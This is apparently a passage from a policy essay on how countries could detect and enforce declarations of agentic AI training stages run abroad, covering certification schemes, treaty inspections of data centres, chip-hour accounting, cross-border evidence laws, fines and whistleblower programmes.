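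Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country does not meet ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties linked to trade were much more likely than others to achieve their aims. Governments may choose trade measures for problems that are easier to solve, so the finding does not prove that the trade link was responsible.

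International agreements often fail because no member wants to bear the cost of punishing another. The proposal deals with this by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with B could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this could make the system brittle. If one very large market left, others might follow.

The great powers probably would not join. They all wanted safe air travel and fewer nuclear-armed states, but in AI they are rivals, and each would suspect the organisation of passing its companies' secrets to the others. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would do the inspecting, and that a smaller group of countries could begin without the rest. A group without the United States or China would control few of the chips, though it could offer a large market if it included the EU.

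The import ban would also be hard to apply to software. Customs officers cannot see where a developer trained a model, so C would depend on the training history anyway. Excluded countries might challenge the ban under trade law, but a precedent supports it. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's judges ruled that the United States had discriminated unfairly when it restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, but in 2001 they accepted a more flexible version. A certification scheme that let countries meet the standard in different ways would probably be more likely to survive a challenge than one that required them to copy a particular law.

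### What treaty inspectors could confirm

Certification relies on B's own officials. A treaty could instead allow inspectors from other countries to visit the data centre. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and an agreement to supply advanced chips only to states with a certified system of regulation.

Inspectors could begin by counting a site's chips. Scher and Thiergart say that counting chips and installing cameras would require no new technology. Inspectors would then account for how the site had used its chips, until the unexplained time was too short for a forbidden run.

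Suppose the data centre in B has 50,000 chips. In 60 days they provide

50,000 × 24 × 60 = 72 million chip-hours

The stage in the earlier calculation needs about 33 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify how the site used 45 million of its chip-hours, only 27 million remain, too few for an undeclared stage of that size at the assumed efficiency. A smaller stage is much harder to rule out. A run the size of INTELLECT-3 would take roughly 0.3 million chip-hours on these machines, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's total to rule one out.

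Establishing what kind of training took place is harder. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, when the data centre cooperated. But it distinguished training from other computing, which is easier than distinguishing one kind of training from another. Rollouts also look much like a model answering customers when observed from outside. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining and note that agreements may later have to address post-training or the everyday running of models. One of their more promising ideas is to limit the data that can flow between groups of chips. This would block large pretraining runs but deliberately leave enough capacity for a model to produce text, so it would reveal little about rollouts.

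Inspectors who could see the records would do much better, because the tasks, scoring programs and rollouts would show whether the model had worked through many steps with tools. To check that the records were genuine, inspectors could repeat part of the declared work. For example, they could apply the recorded rollouts to the weights from before an update and see whether they got nearly the same new weights. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but no such data centre exists yet. A successful check would confirm that the declared stage took place as described, but it could not rule out undeclared stages.

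Inspectors could probably recognise an agentic stage if the developer gave them its records, but not reliably from power meters and network traffic alone. Better chips would only partly help. A meter built into a chip could count operations, but the count would be the same whether the model was learning to write poetry or operate a computer. Devices that compared a chip's memory with the declared work could reveal more. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Even if work had begun at the start of 2026, enough controls would be in use by mid-2031 at the earliest.

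A treaty would also need a sound definition of what developers must declare. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would come down before completing a full orbit, and a better-worded ban followed only in 1979. A definition of agentic training based on the number of steps in a task or the name of a training method could go out of date just as quickly. A treaty that states its purpose and lets an expert body revise the details would be safer.

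### Models that never go on sale

Some of the most capable agents may never have an outside customer. The remedies differ greatly in how well they cover these models.

| Remedy | When an authority could learn of the stage | Does it cover a model that never goes on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Training history as a condition of sale | Before the sale | No |
| Duty on the company and its group | Before training | Yes, if the developer's home country has the duty |
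| Reports from cloud companies | During or soon after training | Yes, at data centres with a duty to report |
| Mutual recognition | Whenever the recognised duty applies | Only if that duty does |
| Certification of countries | Before training, under the proposed licences | Yes, in certified countries |
| Treaty with inspection | During or after training | Yes, in member countries |

For internal models, a market country depends on the developer's home country, the host country, or the data centre's owner. Certification would help by giving the home and host governments a commercial reason to act. It would still not cover an agent that a company trained and used entirely within uncertified countries, unless the company needed chips from a member state.

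### Enforcing a duty when the evidence is abroad

If A suspects the developer ran an undeclared stage in B, it can order the developer to hand over the logs. The developer may answer that B's law forbids this. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. American courts do not always accept this excuse. In a 1987 case about two French aircraft makers, the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order the companies to produce evidence despite a French blocking law.

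When two such laws conflict, a company subject to both has to break one. A could prevent this by allowing its developers to run declared stages only in places where they can lawfully supply the records, or by requiring them to keep a copy of the records in A. C can go further and put the burden of proof on the seller, as drug regulators do when they disregard trial data they cannot check. C could then keep a model off the market because its training history was incomplete, without having to prove what happened in B.

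Fines work if they are large in relation to the chance of getting caught. A developer that weighed only the money would obey if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that it has to pay, F is the fine and G is what it gains by staying silent. The earlier estimate put the cost of writing a declaration at $200,000. With a 10% chance of punishment, a fine above $2 million would be enough. If secrecy were worth $50 million to the developer, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. A fixed maximum of a few million dollars would then be useless, but the EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would allow a fine of $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion.

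Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so C may be unable to collect a fine from a developer with no money or property in C. It can still exclude the developer's products, but that is a severe punishment that would also hurt local businesses that rely on the model. A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a popular model over a missing document, and developers know this. Smaller steps, such as a ban on new customers until the developer provides the document, would be a more believable threat.

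Employees may be the best source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims about AI development. An agentic stage needs people to design tasks, choose rewards and watch for problems, and in the running example many of them still work in A. These employees know what the model was learning, which a power meter cannot measure.

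The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, and in 2014 it awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. But the same year, an appeals court held that American securities law's protection against retaliation did not cover a Siemens employee in China. A declaration duty should therefore expressly protect staff at foreign sites, although A can enforce that protection only against companies within its reach.

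Premise 5 is therefore weak for a large developer based in a country that applies its duty worldwide. Authorities there can reach most of the company's staff, records and money, so it would risk a great deal by hiding something fairly easy to declare. The premise is much stronger for a foreign developer that sells nothing in the countries concerned and owns its data centre. Authorities in those countries may never hear of the training stage, and if they did, they would have little to threaten the developer with.

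### Reasons to leave part of the gap open

Closing the gap completely would require nearly every country with a large data centre to take part. Lancieri expects harmonisation to begin with clubs of countries that have similar interests, and to meet resistance because the stakes are high. Compliance would also add costs for developers. If 20 countries each demanded a different declaration costing $200,000, a developer would spend $4 million on every stage. That is tolerable for a stage that costs $100 million to run, but it would ruin a small company or a university group. A common form and a high threshold would remove most of this burden, but the threshold would miss some small runs.

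Countries may also resent a duty that follows companies onto their territory. B might see A's demand for records from a data centre in B as interference, and respond with a blocking law or demands of its own. A should therefore ask its own companies for information before trying anything that needs B's cooperation. Import bans and chip restrictions are much more likely to provoke retaliation, and a government that used them over missing paperwork could lose support for using them in more serious cases.

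Lancieri and colleagues also see value in a "benign fragmentation" in which countries regulate AI according to their own values and tolerate some arbitrage. They think it works best when compliance is cheap and companies do not depend heavily on economies of scale. AI developers do depend on scale, but a declaration does not require them to build a separate model for each country, so that dependence is less of a problem here than it would be under rules on how a model must behave.

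Another argument for variety is that no government has yet tried to collect declarations of agentic training, so nobody knows which questions would produce useful answers. One country might ask for the rewards, another for samples of rollouts, and a third for a short notice followed by an interview. After a few years they could compare what they had learned and how many developers had gone elsewhere. A worldwide standard adopted now would commit every country to one guess. The standard might also be weak, since Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies could capture the process and get governments to agree on rules that mainly serve business.

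Waiting is harder to justify for the largest training stages. If an undeclared agent could cause serious harm in several countries, one country's experiment with no reporting requirement could harm the others. Governments could agree early that developers must report these stages somewhere, and leave smaller ones to national rules.
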